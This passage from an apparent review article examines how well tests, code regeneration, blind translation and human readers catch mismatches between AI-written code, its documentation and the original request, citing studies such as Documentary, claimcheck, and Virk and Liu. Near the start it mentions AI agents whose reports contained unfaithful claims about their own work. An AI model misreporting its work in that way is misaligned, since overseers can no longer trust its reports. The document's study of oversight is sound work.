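
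Some accurate comments failed because a test needed a missing file. In another case, the comment was only a notice that a function was out of date and might be removed in a later version. The model treated this as a claim that the function no longer had any effect and wrote a test for it, which failed because the function still worked.

Newer models may be better at this kind of checking. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports together with the records of their work. When they asked it to find unfaithful claims without further guidance, it caught 60% of them. With a procedure built around known types of error, it caught 87%, and about nine in ten of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. It had much more evidence than GPT-3.5 did, since the records often showed directly whether something had happened.

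With AI-written code, a failed test is useful whether the documentation or the code is wrong. Kang and colleagues could assume that established Java projects were correct and attribute a failed test to the comment. In a new program, a comment that contradicts the code may describe what the user wanted, in which case the test has exposed a bug. A passing test is less informative because the documentation and the code can share a mistake. If the shop's documentation and code both use a cut-off of 180 days, every test made from that documented cut-off will pass, and only the manager can point out that it should have been 12 months. If the documentation omits the cut-off, no test made from the documentation will check it.

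## Testing a description by rebuilding the code from it

Tests written from a description can't check what the description leaves out, but rebuilding the program from it can expose an omission. Suppose the documentation for the shop's program says that it removes inactive customers but gives no cut-off. A model rebuilding the program from this documentation has to make one up. If it picks 365 days and the real program uses 180, the two programs behave differently, which shows that the documentation is missing the cut-off.

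Documentary, a research tool published in 2026, uses this idea to define documentation as equivalent to code if a model can use the documentation to write code that behaves the same way. The test also catches some false statements. If a summary describes the expected algorithm but the code does something else, the model will rebuild the expected algorithm, and the rebuilt code will behave differently from the original.

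### Revising the text until the code comes back

Documentary writes docstrings for one function at a time, in a loop:

1. A model sees the surrounding file, the function's name and inputs, and its docstring, but not the function's body. It writes a new body.
2. The model compares the new body with the original, lists the differences and decides whether the two are equivalent.
3. If they are not, the model looks for the part of the docstring that caused each difference and corrects it. Where the docstring didn't cover the point at all, the model adds a sentence.
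4. The model tries again with the revised docstring. The loop ends when it judges the two bodies equivalent or runs out of attempts.

One of the researchers' examples is "soft_br", a short function that produces a line break inside a paragraph in Markdown, a simple text format. The function calls another function, "pbr", and then sets a variable called "br_toggle" to two spaces. The model's first reconstruction wrote the line break directly instead of calling "pbr", did not set "br_toggle", and added a check for whether the text was inside a quotation. The comparison found all three differences and produced a case in which they change the output. Inside a quotation, the rebuilt function would print a "> " that the original doesn't.

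The revised docstring explained that the function signals a paragraph boundary and sets "br_toggle" to two spaces, and the next reconstruction matched the original. The docstring never mentions "pbr". The model presumably inferred from the rest of the file that signalling a paragraph boundary meant calling "pbr", but someone who reads only the docstring doesn't have that context.

### Results on 238 functions

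The researchers tried Documentary on 238 functions from 12 Python projects. Half of the functions had nine lines or fewer, and the longest had 168. To score a docstring, they had a model rebuild the function from it and ran the project's own tests on the result. The rebuilt function passed in 81 cases (34.0%) when the docstring was written with a single prompt, and in 127 cases (53.4%) when Documentary wrote it.

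The loop helped a good deal, but it still failed for nearly half of the functions, and more often for the longer ones. The model was GPT-4.1 nano, which is small, cheap and now well out of date, so a current one would probably do better. Some failures may also have come from the model that rebuilt the code rather than from the docstring. But the researchers only required the tests to cover half of each function, so some rebuilt functions that passed may still differ from the originals in ways that no test checked. Time and money are unlikely to be obstacles, since a docstring took 34 seconds and cost less than one cent on average.

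Tests confirmed only 66.4% of the docstrings that Documentary marked as equivalent. The rest were marked wrongly, either because the model failed to detect a difference or because a second reconstruction from the same docstring differed from the first.

The Documentary paper gives a higher figure for this precision, 88.9%, where it tests whether docstrings written with one model also work for others. GPT-5 nano rebuilt 89.6% of the functions from docstrings that Documentary had declared equivalent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rebuilt 74.7%. The paper compares these results with 88.9% for GPT-4.1 nano, which scored 66.4% in the main experiment, and doesn't explain the difference. Some figures may come from an earlier round of experiments. The abstract also reports gains of 12.8–24.5% in predicting what functions return, while the results table shows gains of 4.0 and 15.9 percentage points. The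 66.4% is the safer figure because it belongs to the main results on the 238 functions, but the comparison between models is hard to interpret until the researchers clear this up.

The prediction experiment measured how much a docstring conveys about a function's behaviour. It gave a model the function's name, inputs and docstring, and a test with one expected value left blank for the model to fill in.

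| Documentation | Functions rebuilt correctly (of 238) | Values predicted correctly (of 480) |
|---|---|---|
| Original docstring | Not reported | 58.3% |
| Docstring from a single prompt | 34.0% | 70.2% |
| Docstring from Documentary | 53.4% | 74.2% |

Documentary's lead over the single prompt is much smaller here, partly because the researchers used the single-prompt docstring whenever the loop failed. Even with the best documentation, the model got a quarter of the values wrong. The researchers had excluded tests that the model couldn't complete when it could see the code, so most of these errors probably come from the documentation.

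### What can pass the test

The model that compares the two bodies has instructions to ignore implicit errors and exceptions, which are failures that no line of code deliberately raises. This keeps the loop from getting stuck on unlikely crashes, but some mismatches are failures of this kind. Suppose the shop's program crashes on a customer with no purchase date, while the rebuilt program skips that customer. The manager would care because the clean-up never finishes, but the model could follow its instructions and call the two programs equivalent.

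The rebuilding model can also fill a gap in the text by guessing correctly. If the shop's documentation doesn't mention people who have never bought anything, the model may well handle them the same way as the model that wrote the program. Richter and Papadakis found that models often share the same wrong reading of an ambiguous request. The two programs then behave identically, the documentation passes, and the manager never learns that there was a choice about how to treat these people.

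The researchers don't report how many functions the model could rebuild without a docstring, using only the name and the surrounding file, so it is hard to know how much of the 53.4% is due to the docstrings. The test shows that a docstring is complete enough for a model that has the file and knows the usual conventions, but the shop manager would need a more complete one.

Replacing the comparing model with something stricter would solve only part of the problem. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested a related method. Models translated 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver, a program that can prove whether two logical formulas are equivalent, then compared the first and last versions. Agreement was useful evidence, since the English had drifted 1.4 to 2.5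 times as far from the original rule when the check failed as when it passed, according to a separate automatic measure. But the two formulas can agree and still misrepresent the rule, so Amrollahi and colleagues treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient.

### A false statement that passed

A docstring can pass even if it contains a false statement. One example in the Documentary paper concerns web security. Browsers normally stop a page on one website from reading data held on another server, unless that server lists the page's site, its "origin", as allowed. In the open-source coding agent OpenHands, a function reads the list of allowed origins from a setting, and uses an empty list if the setting hasn't been filled in. Documentary's docstring wrongly describes this case as "an empty tuple, allowing all origins" (a tuple is a kind of list).

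The last three words are wrong. The function passes its list to a ready-made component, whose source code appears in FastAPI's *Middleware*. That component allows every origin only if the list contains an asterisk. Otherwise, it allows only the origins on the list, unless the programmer has supplied a separate matching pattern. According to OpenHands, its version also lets through requests from the user's own computer and applies the standard rules to all others. When the setting is left blank, the list is empty, so the program blocks nearly everyone, although the docstring describes it as open to everyone.

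The researchers present this docstring as equivalent and use it to show how good documentation helps a model predict that the list will be empty, which the model did correctly. The false phrase describes what happens as a result of the list being empty. No line of the function depends on that phrase, so a model will write the same code with or without it.

The phrase "allowing all origins" could be the most important part of the text for a reviewer. A reader who doesn't program may find "an empty tuple" meaningless and rely entirely on that phrase. A reviewer who wants the server closed to outsiders would object to code that already closes it, while one who wants it open would approve code that blocks the server's intended users, which is a false acceptance. Regeneration checks the technical details fairly well, but it can miss errors in the explanations of purpose and effect that non-programmers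 depend on.

Documentary's docstrings can also be long, by default up to as many lines as the function itself. The researchers tested limits of half, one, two and three times the function's length, and the default gave the best success and precision. They suspect that longer docstrings contain unnecessary information that confuses the model. If so, asking for more detail isn't a reliable way to fix omissions. A text as long as the code saves little reading, although it could still help someone who can't read code.

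### What eleven developers thought of the docstrings

The researchers also gave Documentary's docstrings to 11 people, who averaged about three years of Python experience. Each person worked on six functions from well-known projects such as Keras, a machine-learning library. Three functions came with their original documentation and three with a docstring from Documentary. Participants first read the function, including its code, and rated how much the docstring helped them understand it. They then received a description of a small change that the project's developers had made, and edited the code to make the same change. They had up to ten minutes per function.

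| Measure | Original documentation | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Help in understanding (1–5) | 2.58 | 3.76 |
| Help in changing the code (1–5) | 2.15 | 2.85 |
| Confidence in the solution (1–5) | 2.73 | 3.30 |
| Difficulty of the task (1–5) | 3.21 | 2.82 |
| Total time in minutes | 6.48 | 6.48 |

Only the two helpfulness ratings differed significantly. The difference for understanding the code is convincing even in such a small group (p = 0.0004), but the difference for changing it is borderline (p = 0.04). The statistical test does not account for the same people rating both kinds of documentation, so the exact p-values call for some caution.

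The ratings are participants' opinions. The researchers could have measured whether participants edited the code correctly, because they chose changes that existing tests could check, but they report no such result. Participants liked the docstrings more and took exactly as long. They may have made fewer mistakes, or only felt better informed. Their higher confidence would be a bad sign if their work was no better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

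The study also can't show whether the docstrings would help someone decide whether to approve a program. The participants could read the code throughout, and nobody asked them to look for mismatches between the code and the docstrings. A developer with no reason to doubt a docstring like the one about allowed origins could have rated it highly.

### Comparing the text with the request

A docstring that is perfect by Documentary's standard matches the code, but the code may still be wrong. The tool's prompts describe the existing function as "the correct implementation", so a wrong cut-off in the shop's program would pass this check, just as it would pass tests made from a comment that repeats the error. Someone still has to compare the docstring with the request to catch such errors.

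Software can do part of this comparison when the request is in writing. Ponnusamy (2025), in *Bridging LLM-Generated Code and Requirements*, had small open models write code for 90 requirements and then reconstruct each requirement from the code. A formula scored how similar the reconstruction was to the original:

score = 0.7 × similarity of meaning + 0.1 × overlap in wording + 0.2 × overlap in keywords

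To score similarity of meaning, a model turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists align. For a program that calculates the area of a circle, the score was 0.62. The tool listed words such as "give" and "formula" as missing, and "json" and "endpoint" as extra. Some of these words could alert a developer to an unwanted feature, but most reflect only different wording. Changing 12 months to 6 would hardly affect the score, although it would matter a great deal to the shop. Ponnusamy didn't test whether the score identifies faulty programs or helps people find them.

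### Reading a proof back without seeing the request

Comparison matters even when a computer has proved something about the code. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, a programmer or a model can write a formal statement, called a lemma, and have the computer prove it. The proof shows that the lemma is true, but the lemma may not mean what the person wanted. Mirchev, Costea and Singh (2024) proposed translating such formal descriptions back into ordinary language for a developer to inspect. In February 2026, Midspiral, a company that makes tools for proving AI-written code correct, released claimcheck, which uses models for both the translation and the comparison.

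Someone first claims that a lemma covers a requirement. One model then translates the lemma into English without seeing the requirement. A second model compares this translation with the requirement and confirms or disputes the claim.

Suppose the shop's requirement is "Remove only customers who have bought nothing in the past 12 months." The lemma, like the postcondition in the introduction, guarantees only that every remaining customer has bought something in that time, so a program that deleted every customer would satisfy it. Reading the requirement first might lead a model to mistranslate the lemma as "The program removes only inactive customers." A model that hasn't seen the requirement is more likely to write "Everyone who remains has bought something in the past 12 months." A reviewer who compares this sentence with the requirement can easily see that it doesn't restrict who gets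 removed.

This tendency to interpret new information in light of earlier information is called anchoring. According to the makers' documentation for Socket's *claimcheck*, reproduced on a site that lists software packages, the blind translation prevents it. The makers tested the tool on 36 requirement-lemma pairs from five small programs. They had deliberately made eight of the lemmas bad. Some were vacuous, some were too weak and some covered too few cases.

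| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Two models, with a blind translation | 104 of 108 (96.3%), over three runs |
| One model that translates and compares in a single prompt | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
| The same prompt given to the coding agent Claude Code | 25 of 36 (69.4%) |
| Confirming every claim without looking | 28 of 36 (77.8%) |

The last row is a calculation added here for comparison. Since 28 of the 36 lemmas were good, a tool that always answered "confirmed" would be more accurate than Claude Code in this test, yet it would never catch a bad lemma. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the detection rate, the share of bad lemmas caught, which matters most to a reviewer. Over its three runs, the blind method judged 24 bad lemmas, eight per run, and made four mistakes across good and bad lemmas together. It therefore caught at least 20 of the 24 bad lemmas (83%), and all of them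 if its mistakes were all on good lemmas. By the same reasoning, the single prompt caught between three and eight of the eight bad lemmas.

The result is promising, but it doesn't isolate the effect of blinding. The two-model version also used a different model for the translation and handled all the lemmas together, while the single prompt handled each pair separately and could return finer verdicts such as "partially justified". The makers blame some of Claude Code's errors on its general-purpose instructions and less structured output. The single prompt and Claude Code each had only one run, and the gap between the first two methods is about four lemmas. The makers also wrote the bad lemmas, which may be easier to spot than mistakes a model makes while trying to satisfy a requirement.

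The blinding may also be incomplete. In one example in the documentation, the requirement is that a counter never goes below zero, and the lemma's code includes its name, "CounterNonNegative". If the translating model receives that name, it has a strong hint about what the lemma should guarantee. Models have relied on misleading names when summarising ordinary code, and a badly written lemma will often still have a name that matches the requirement. Replacing the names with placeholders before translation would be an easy precaution.

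According to Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck*, a later version applies the same check directly to documentation, testing whether a plain-English "contract" beside a function accurately describes the conditions that the computer has proved. Under one such contract, a function moves a number into a given range and the result never falls outside it. If the proof covers only the second part, a function that always returned the lowest number in the range would satisfy it. A blind translation of the proved condition, "The result lies within the range", would reveal that the condition doesn't link the result to the original number.

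In all these versions, the comparison needs a written requirement. If the shop manager never wrote anything about people who have not bought anything yet, claimcheck has no requirement about them to compare with a lemma. A translation might still mention those people, but the manager would have to read it and recognise the problem.

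## Business users looking for flaws in explained data analyses

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu tested how well business users find flaws when the text they read is accurate. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data in their decisions at least once a month. None had professional experience in programming or data science, so they were in much the same position as the shop manager.

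The business users read about analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary TV company. For each of eight tasks, the model Llama 3.1 70B wrote code, revised it until it ran without an error, and then explained its methods and results in ordinary language. The users saw the explanation but not the code.

Virk and Liu reviewed and corrected the explanations so that each described the code accurately and completely in terms a non-technical reader could follow. They also excluded faults visible only in the code, such as calls to nonexistent library functions. The experiment therefore tests the last of the three conditions for catching a mismatch, that the reader recognises what is wrong.

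A highlighted note with each task warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants first had to restate the method in their own words, which made skimming difficult, and then list any shortcomings, including missing steps. Everyone received $8, and the three who did best received another $6.

### What ten readers found

The ten people in the first survey didn't find any of the flaws consistently. Many flaws were found by only one person. Nobody noticed some of the flaws that Virk and Liu classed as safety-critical, meaning they could lead to a bad business decision.

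| Task | Flaw in the analysis | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tried only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It didn't consider holidays | Fewer than half |
| Adjust advertising and other influences, within reasonable ranges, to maximise sales | It never went beyond the ranges in the past data | None |
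| Add new variables that help to predict sales | It left out useful ones | None |

A lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this. Virk and Liu report that participants identified 79 flaws. About 72% involved technical content, so people without training could criticise an analysis, and about 41% required neither technical nor marketing knowledge (the categories overlap). These percentages don't give whole numbers out of 79 but do out of 54, so participants may have found 54 different flaws and reported them 79 times in total, about one report for each of the 80 times someone read an explanation.

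Some of the criticism was wrong. One participant thought the analysis should use more of the data for testing a model than for training it, although analysts normally do the opposite. Others described the method in general terms and approved of it. A marketing associate saw no obvious deficiencies in an analysis that compared two prediction models, and thought the comparison was a productive idea. This was a reasonable opinion of the plan, but it didn't address whether the winning model's predictions were any good.

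### One price and no holidays

An analyst can find the best price in a range by predicting sales at several prices and comparing the predictions. In an invented example, predicted weekly sales are $60,000 at a price of $1,000 and $70,000 at a price of $850. An analyst who tested only $1,000 would miss the better price, and a manager who relied on that analysis would give up $10,000 a week in sales.

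Readers can see the problem without statistics, because they have both the request, which includes a range, and the explanation, which gives only one price. Half of the participants still missed it. The calculation in the introduction used the assumption that readers recognise half of the mismatches stated in a text. Virk and Liu call this flaw relatively obvious, so that rate is probably too optimistic for most other flaws.

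The holiday flaw is harder to notice because everything the explanation states may be correct. It discusses the sales peaks but doesn't consider holidays, so a reader has to think about what usually causes sales peaks and check whether the analysis covered it. Marketing professionals know that holidays affect sales, but most of them didn't notice the omission. The request didn't specify which causes to consider, so this is also a case of underspecification.

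### Why omissions are harder to notice

Participants generally reported explicit errors more often than missing elements. Consumer psychologists call this kind of blind spot "omission neglect". *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) explains that people tend to judge by the information in front of them and ignore what is missing.

Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, suggest how this happens. They had 171 students read comments on four features of a bicycle. Some students read about its frame, comfort, cornering and styling, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. The researchers then took the text away and asked which features matter most in judging a bicycle. On average, students listed 2.25 of the four features they had read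 about and 1.23 of the other group's four. The text had apparently influenced which features they considered important.

An explanation of a data analysis could have the same effect. If it discusses promotions and advertising, the reader may judge how well the analysis handled them and never ask about holidays.

Expertise seems to help, since the 18 students who knew most about bicycles showed no clear preference for the features they had read about. Virk and Liu's participants had relevant expertise too, but in marketing rather than data analysis. Virk and Liu think the participants had trouble applying what they knew in an unfamiliar technical context.

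It may also help to think about the criteria first. In another experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, students read about three features of a car, then divided 100% of importance among a list of features and "all other attributes". When the list contained only those three features, they received 81%. When it contained nine, the same three received 35%. Students who saw the short list could have assigned the importance of the unlisted features to "all other attributes", but mostly didn't.

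This suggests that the shop manager should write down what the program must do, including the backup, before reading the description. Virk and Liu's participants had a general instruction to look for missing steps, which is weaker than a written list. But choosing a bicycle or a car is quite different from reviewing a program, so someone would need to test whether such a checklist works for generated documentation.

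Stating a choice doesn't guarantee that readers will question it either. In the third task in the table, the analysis kept advertising and other influences within their past ranges. Nobody objected, even though Virk and Liu had made sure the explanations were complete and spending more on advertising than ever before is an obvious way to try to raise sales. The limit may have looked sensible because the request asked for reasonable ranges. Readers seem most likely to object when the text conflicts with something they already have in mind, as a single price conflicts with a range.

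Omissions can also mislead expert reviewers. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), which uses AI agents to study how prior beliefs bias data analysis, points out that a reviewer can judge whether a reported analysis is valid but often can't tell whether someone chose it from many others because it supported a preferred conclusion.

### Numbered steps and suggested alternatives

Virk and Liu thought readers might have missed so much because the AI's decisions were hard to spot in paragraphs of text, or because readers couldn't imagine what else the AI could have done. In a second survey, they divided each explanation into numbered steps, and in one version they also listed two plausible alternatives for each decision. Each of 18 new participants read four explanations with steps only and four with steps and alternatives, so nine people saw each version of each task.

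| Layout | Participants who noticed that the analysis tried only one price |
|---|---|
| Original text | 5 of 10 |
| Numbered steps | 8 of 9 |
| Numbered steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Breaking the text into steps may have made the single price easier to notice, and adding alternatives may have hidden it again among technical details. However, this was the only flaw for which steps alone made a substantial difference, and the groups are tiny. Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small counts, gives p-values of about 0.14 for steps alone against the original text and 0.13 for steps alone against steps with alternatives, so both differences could easily be due to chance.

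For the prediction models, the analysis reported a mean squared error of about 134 million. This figure is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. Even its square root, about 11,600, means little to a manager who doesn't know how large sales normally are. One of the alternatives was R-squared, the share of the variation in sales that a model explains, which was described as more intuitive. That description pointed almost directly to the flaw, and a reader could have concluded from it that the reported figure was hard to interpret. But Virk and Liu found that technical alternatives often had little effect, even when they pointed to a real shortcoming.

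Alternatives appeared to help with other tasks. Participants who had them found the most flaws, by a large margin, when the task was to add variables, adjust the influences on sales, compare weeks with similar marketing or explain sales peaks. These flaws were not directly related to the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest seeing other options may have made people think harder in general, but call this early evidence.

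The results may instead reflect differences between the participants. Participants found more flaws with alternatives on tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7, and more with steps alone on tasks 2, 4 and 8. Each participant alternated between the two layouts. If they did the tasks in numerical order, the same nine people had alternatives for every odd-numbered task and steps alone for every even-numbered one. Those nine would then have found more flaws than the others in all seven tasks, whichever layout they had, perhaps because they were better reviewers.

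The paper doesn't specify the order, so this is only a possibility. It would also explain the gap between 8 of 9 and 4 of 9 for the price flaw, since pricing was task 4. Virk and Liu report that individuals differed greatly in how well they used the alternatives, and that these differences were unrelated to professional experience or time spent.

A more recent experiment also found that working in steps improved understanding more clearly than it improved error detection. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built a spreadsheet agent that pauses after each step, explains it and lets the user change it. They compared it with an ordinary agent that makes all its changes at once and then summarises them. The 16 participants, mostly graduate students, explained the agent's work in more depth after using the stepwise version. But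 they completed about the same share of the task (53% against 50%) and detected only 2.12 problems per session against 1.75, a count that includes problems the tool itself flagged.

In an earlier trial of a simpler version, all eight participants wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what to check. Showing more steps can also make people less careful. One participant in the main experiment trusted the stepwise agent more and felt less need to be thorough.

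### Graphs and concrete results

Some of Virk and Liu's participants wanted to see graphs and actual forecasts rather than descriptions of statistical methods. A chief marketing officer complained that with the prediction models, "we're just supposed to trust the results". A marketing manager found the alternatives broadly helpful but thought many decision-makers would prefer recommendations and a more visual report.

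Scientists who check AI-written analyses of their own data also use more than the text. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten biologists using Claude Science, an AI tool for scientific analysis, on images of tissue. The tool provided code and explanations, but all ten also inspected images to assess its work, and four opened their data or results in a separate image viewer they already knew. The biologists could compare a result with the tissue it was supposed to describe, whereas Virk and Liu's participants had only a text about an imaginary company.

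A graph can hide a choice just as a summary can. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) had 20 people with no training in data visualisation make charts with ChatGPT. Two of them produced nearly identical line charts of film budgets and takings over time, except that the trends went in opposite directions. ChatGPT had plotted the average per film in one chart and the total for all films in the other. If studios release ten films with an average budget of $20 million one year and twenty with an average of $15 million the next, the average falls by a quarter while the total rises from $200 million to $300 million.

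ChatGPT often didn't disclose such choices, and participants were often unaware of them. Several expressed doubts about its work, but Lee and colleagues found only three attempts in 60 sessions to check the data or calculations. Knowing which questions to ask takes some training. According to *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), professional analysts needed to understand operations such as sums, averages and counts to verify how the AI had grouped the data.

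### How much weight the surveys can bear

One survey had ten participants and the other had 18, so the exact detection rates mean little. The broader finding is more convincing, because the ten people in the smaller survey missed so many different flaws under favourable conditions. They had accurate explanations, explicit warnings and a financial incentive, and they knew their job was to find mistakes. Someone using an AI tool at work may have none of these advantages, but they would know their own business and data, and Virk and Liu acknowledge that people might detect more errors in their usual work.

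The list of flaws is partly a matter of opinion. Virk and Liu identified at least one in every analysis and added those that participants found. Trying only one price when asked for the best price in a range is clearly an error. Leaving out a variable for the delayed effect of marketing is closer to a missed improvement, and a manager who doesn't mention it may not have overlooked anything they care about. Every analysis in the surveys had a flaw, so the results can't show how often such readers would reject good work.

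Llama 3.1 70B is several generations old, and current models would make fewer of these mistakes, but they still made some in 2026. Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026), in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, asked models to work out which suppliers' products had caused quality problems in a simulated supply chain. GPT-5.4 scored highest, averaging 0.87 out of 1, but most of the 15 configurations varied too much between runs to work unsupervised. *Fail Loudly* (2026) found that plausible but wrong results persisted even in a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checked its own work.

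The model's age matters less for the survey findings about readers, because Virk and Liu had corrected the explanations. But if newer models mainly eliminate the obvious errors, business users could find the remaining ones harder to spot than a single price in a range.

### Beginners reading the code itself

People with little training are unlikely to do better by reading the code. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 students who had completed one introductory programming course. For each of five small problems, the students read a description of what a function should do and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read AI-written code for the same problem and predicted the code's actual output, which was not always the intended one.

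One problem was to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list alphabetically. For "cat" and "dog", the answer is "god" and "tac". A faulty version of the code reversed the words again after sorting, so it would return "dog" and "cat".

The students got all three predictions right in 59% of the 160 cases when working from the description, but in only 32.5% when working from the code. Even when they understood the description, they failed on the code more than half the time. More than half reported unfamiliar language features, and 13 of the 32 reported library functions they didn't know. The code came from Code Llama, which is now very old, but Zi and colleagues thought the code was typically concise, idiomatic Python, which current models can easily write too.

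These percentages aren't comparable with Virk and Liu's results. Predicting an exact output is harder than noticing that something is wrong, and half of the students said they had sometimes sensed a fault but couldn't work out what the code would return. The descriptions were also requests written by other students, not documentation generated from the code. The experiment suggests that beginners understand English more easily than code, but not that a description of faulty code would help them find the fault.

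Students did worse when the code was faulty, although they knew it might be. At least once, 29 of the 32 students gave a wrong answer for the code that matched their answer for the description. They had apparently predicted what the code should do, much as GPT-4 sometimes summarised the familiar version of an algorithm instead of the altered one. Only three students mentioned making this mistake. More training doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since Kaufman and Murali found that programmers were also poor judges of AI-written assertions.

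## Programmers judging AI-written assertions with and without explanations

Unlike Virk and Liu's business users, programmers can compare a description with the code, though they still do much of this checking themselves. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a survey of practitioners, 78% of respondents relied on manual review to check AI-written code, and 46% relied on automated tests. The same share, 78%, used AI to explain code to them.

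Programmers have less to read if a model writes an assertion about what a function must do and they review that instead of the whole function. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues had models write such assertions, called postconditions, from plain-English descriptions of functions. GPT-4 wrote correct ones for up to 96% of a set of short Python exercises. According to Lahiri, who worked on the study, the postconditions also caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects.

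Newer models still make mistakes in assertions, so reviewers still have errors to find. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a program for which Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote a weak or wrong postcondition. The proof checker accepted the program each time, and only tests exposed the errors.

### One function and two assertions

Kaufman and Murali paired each of 26 short Python functions with one correct and one incorrect assertion from Endres and colleagues' collection. Participants saw a function, its docstring and one of the two assertions. They had to assume the function worked properly and decide whether the assertion accurately described its behaviour. Two-thirds of the 86 participants were professional developers, and most had between one and ten years of programming experience.

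In this experiment, an assertion is incorrect if it raises an error for at least one permissible input even when the function returns the right result, and correct otherwise.

The function "common" takes two lists and returns the items they share, sorted and without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The correct assertion checks that every returned item occurs in both lists and that the result stays the same when Python removes repeats and sorts it. The result [1] passes both checks.

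The incorrect assertion works out an answer of its own and compares it with the result:

1. Go through the first list and keep each item that also occurs in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result.
2. Sort the items kept.
3. Require the result to equal this sorted list.

With the lists above, step 1 keeps both 1s, because the second list contains a 1 and the result contains exactly one 1. The assertion therefore expects 1, 1 and rejects the right answer. For these two lists, it accepts only an empty result.

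Among participants who judged the correct assertion, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who judged the incorrect assertion recognised it as incorrect. The mistake is easy to miss because the phrase "exactly once" looks like the rule against repeats, but the assertion counts occurrences in the result and doesn't handle repeats in the first list. Neither of the docstring's two examples has a repeat in its first list, so the incorrect assertion passes both.

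A function that always returned an empty list would satisfy even the correct assertion. Lahiri described the same gap in a specification for the same task. In the experiment, such gaps are a matter of completeness, which participants rated separately.

### Accuracy, confidence and time

Across all the functions, participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct and 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Random guessing would have caught about as many of the incorrect assertions, but it would also have rejected half of the correct ones. The odds of a right judgement were nearly three times as high for correct assertions as for incorrect ones (p < 0.001). This result is strong but exploratory, because Kaufman and Murali designed the experiment to study comments and noticed the difference during the analysis.

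Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly. A team therefore couldn't find the incorrect assertions its reviewers had accepted by asking them which approvals they felt unsure about.

Participants who caught an incorrect assertion spent 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one spent 97. For correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds). Those who caught an error may have taken longer to confirm a suspicion, so it doesn't follow that making people wait would improve their judgement.

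Kaufman and Murali suggest two reasons for the low detection rate. People may tend to approve what an AI offers (acceptance bias), or they may find it harder to spot a fault in a logical statement than to confirm that the statement is right. Their results for individual functions help distinguish between these explanations. The table shows acceptance rates calculated from the published accuracy figures, assuming that every answer was yes or no.

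| Function | What it does | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| common | Finds the items two lists share | 92% | 90% |
| has_close_elements | Checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold | 77% | 82% |
| match_parens | Checks whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that the brackets balance | 18% | 18% |
| choose_num | Finds the largest even number in a range | 61% | 40% |
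| any_int | Checks whether one of three whole numbers is the sum of the other two | 82% | 25% |

For the first three functions, participants accepted both assertions at almost the same rate, so they apparently couldn't tell the correct one from the incorrect one. Nearly everyone approved when both looked plausible, but most people rejected even the correct assertion when both looked suspicious, as with match_parens. A general willingness to approve AI output can't explain those rejections. There were only about 14 answers per assertion, and Kaufman and Murali picked these functions as the extremes, but the pattern suggests that participants judged many assertions by how plausible they looked.

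An incorrect assertion can differ only slightly from a correct one. Kaufman and Murali describe an incorrect assertion for has_close_elements that skips every pair of equal values to avoid comparing a number with itself. Given the numbers 2, 2 and 9 and a threshold of 1, the function correctly reports a close pair, but the assertion skips the two 2s, finds only gaps of 7, and raises an error.

### What an approval is worth

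The following calculation is not from the study, but it shows what these accuracy rates would mean in practice. Suppose 10 out of 100 assertions are wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90 correct assertions | 66.5 | 23.5 |
| 10 incorrect assertions | 5.1 | 4.9 |

Of the 71.6 accepted assertions, 5.1 are still wrong. The review reduces the share of wrong assertions from 10% to 7.1%, but also rejects 26% of the correct ones. Someone would then have to deal with the 28.4 rejected assertions, about five in six of which are correct.

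An approval multiplies the odds that an assertion is correct by about 1.45 (0.739/0.510). If half of the assertions were wrong, 41% of the approved ones would be wrong.

The calculation assumes that people would perform as well when errors are rare as they did in the experiment, where half of the assertions were incorrect. Someone who has just approved twenty correct assertions in a row may check the next one less carefully, in which case the real figures would be worse.

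Hiring more experienced reviewers might not help much. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, knowledge of Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. Few participants had decades of experience, though, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for specialists.

### Judging how much an assertion covers

Participants were somewhat better at sensing how much an assertion covers. Endres and colleagues had devised a measure of this based on mutation, except that they didn't alter single operators. They asked models to solve each problem many times and kept the solutions that failed a test, because such failures resemble real mistakes more closely. An assertion's score is

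score = incorrect programs that the assertion catches / all incorrect programs tried

Suppose there are four incorrect versions of "common". One returns the items in descending order, one keeps repeats, one returns everything in the first list, and one always returns an empty list. The correct assertion catches the first three, so it scores 0.75. (The example is invented.)

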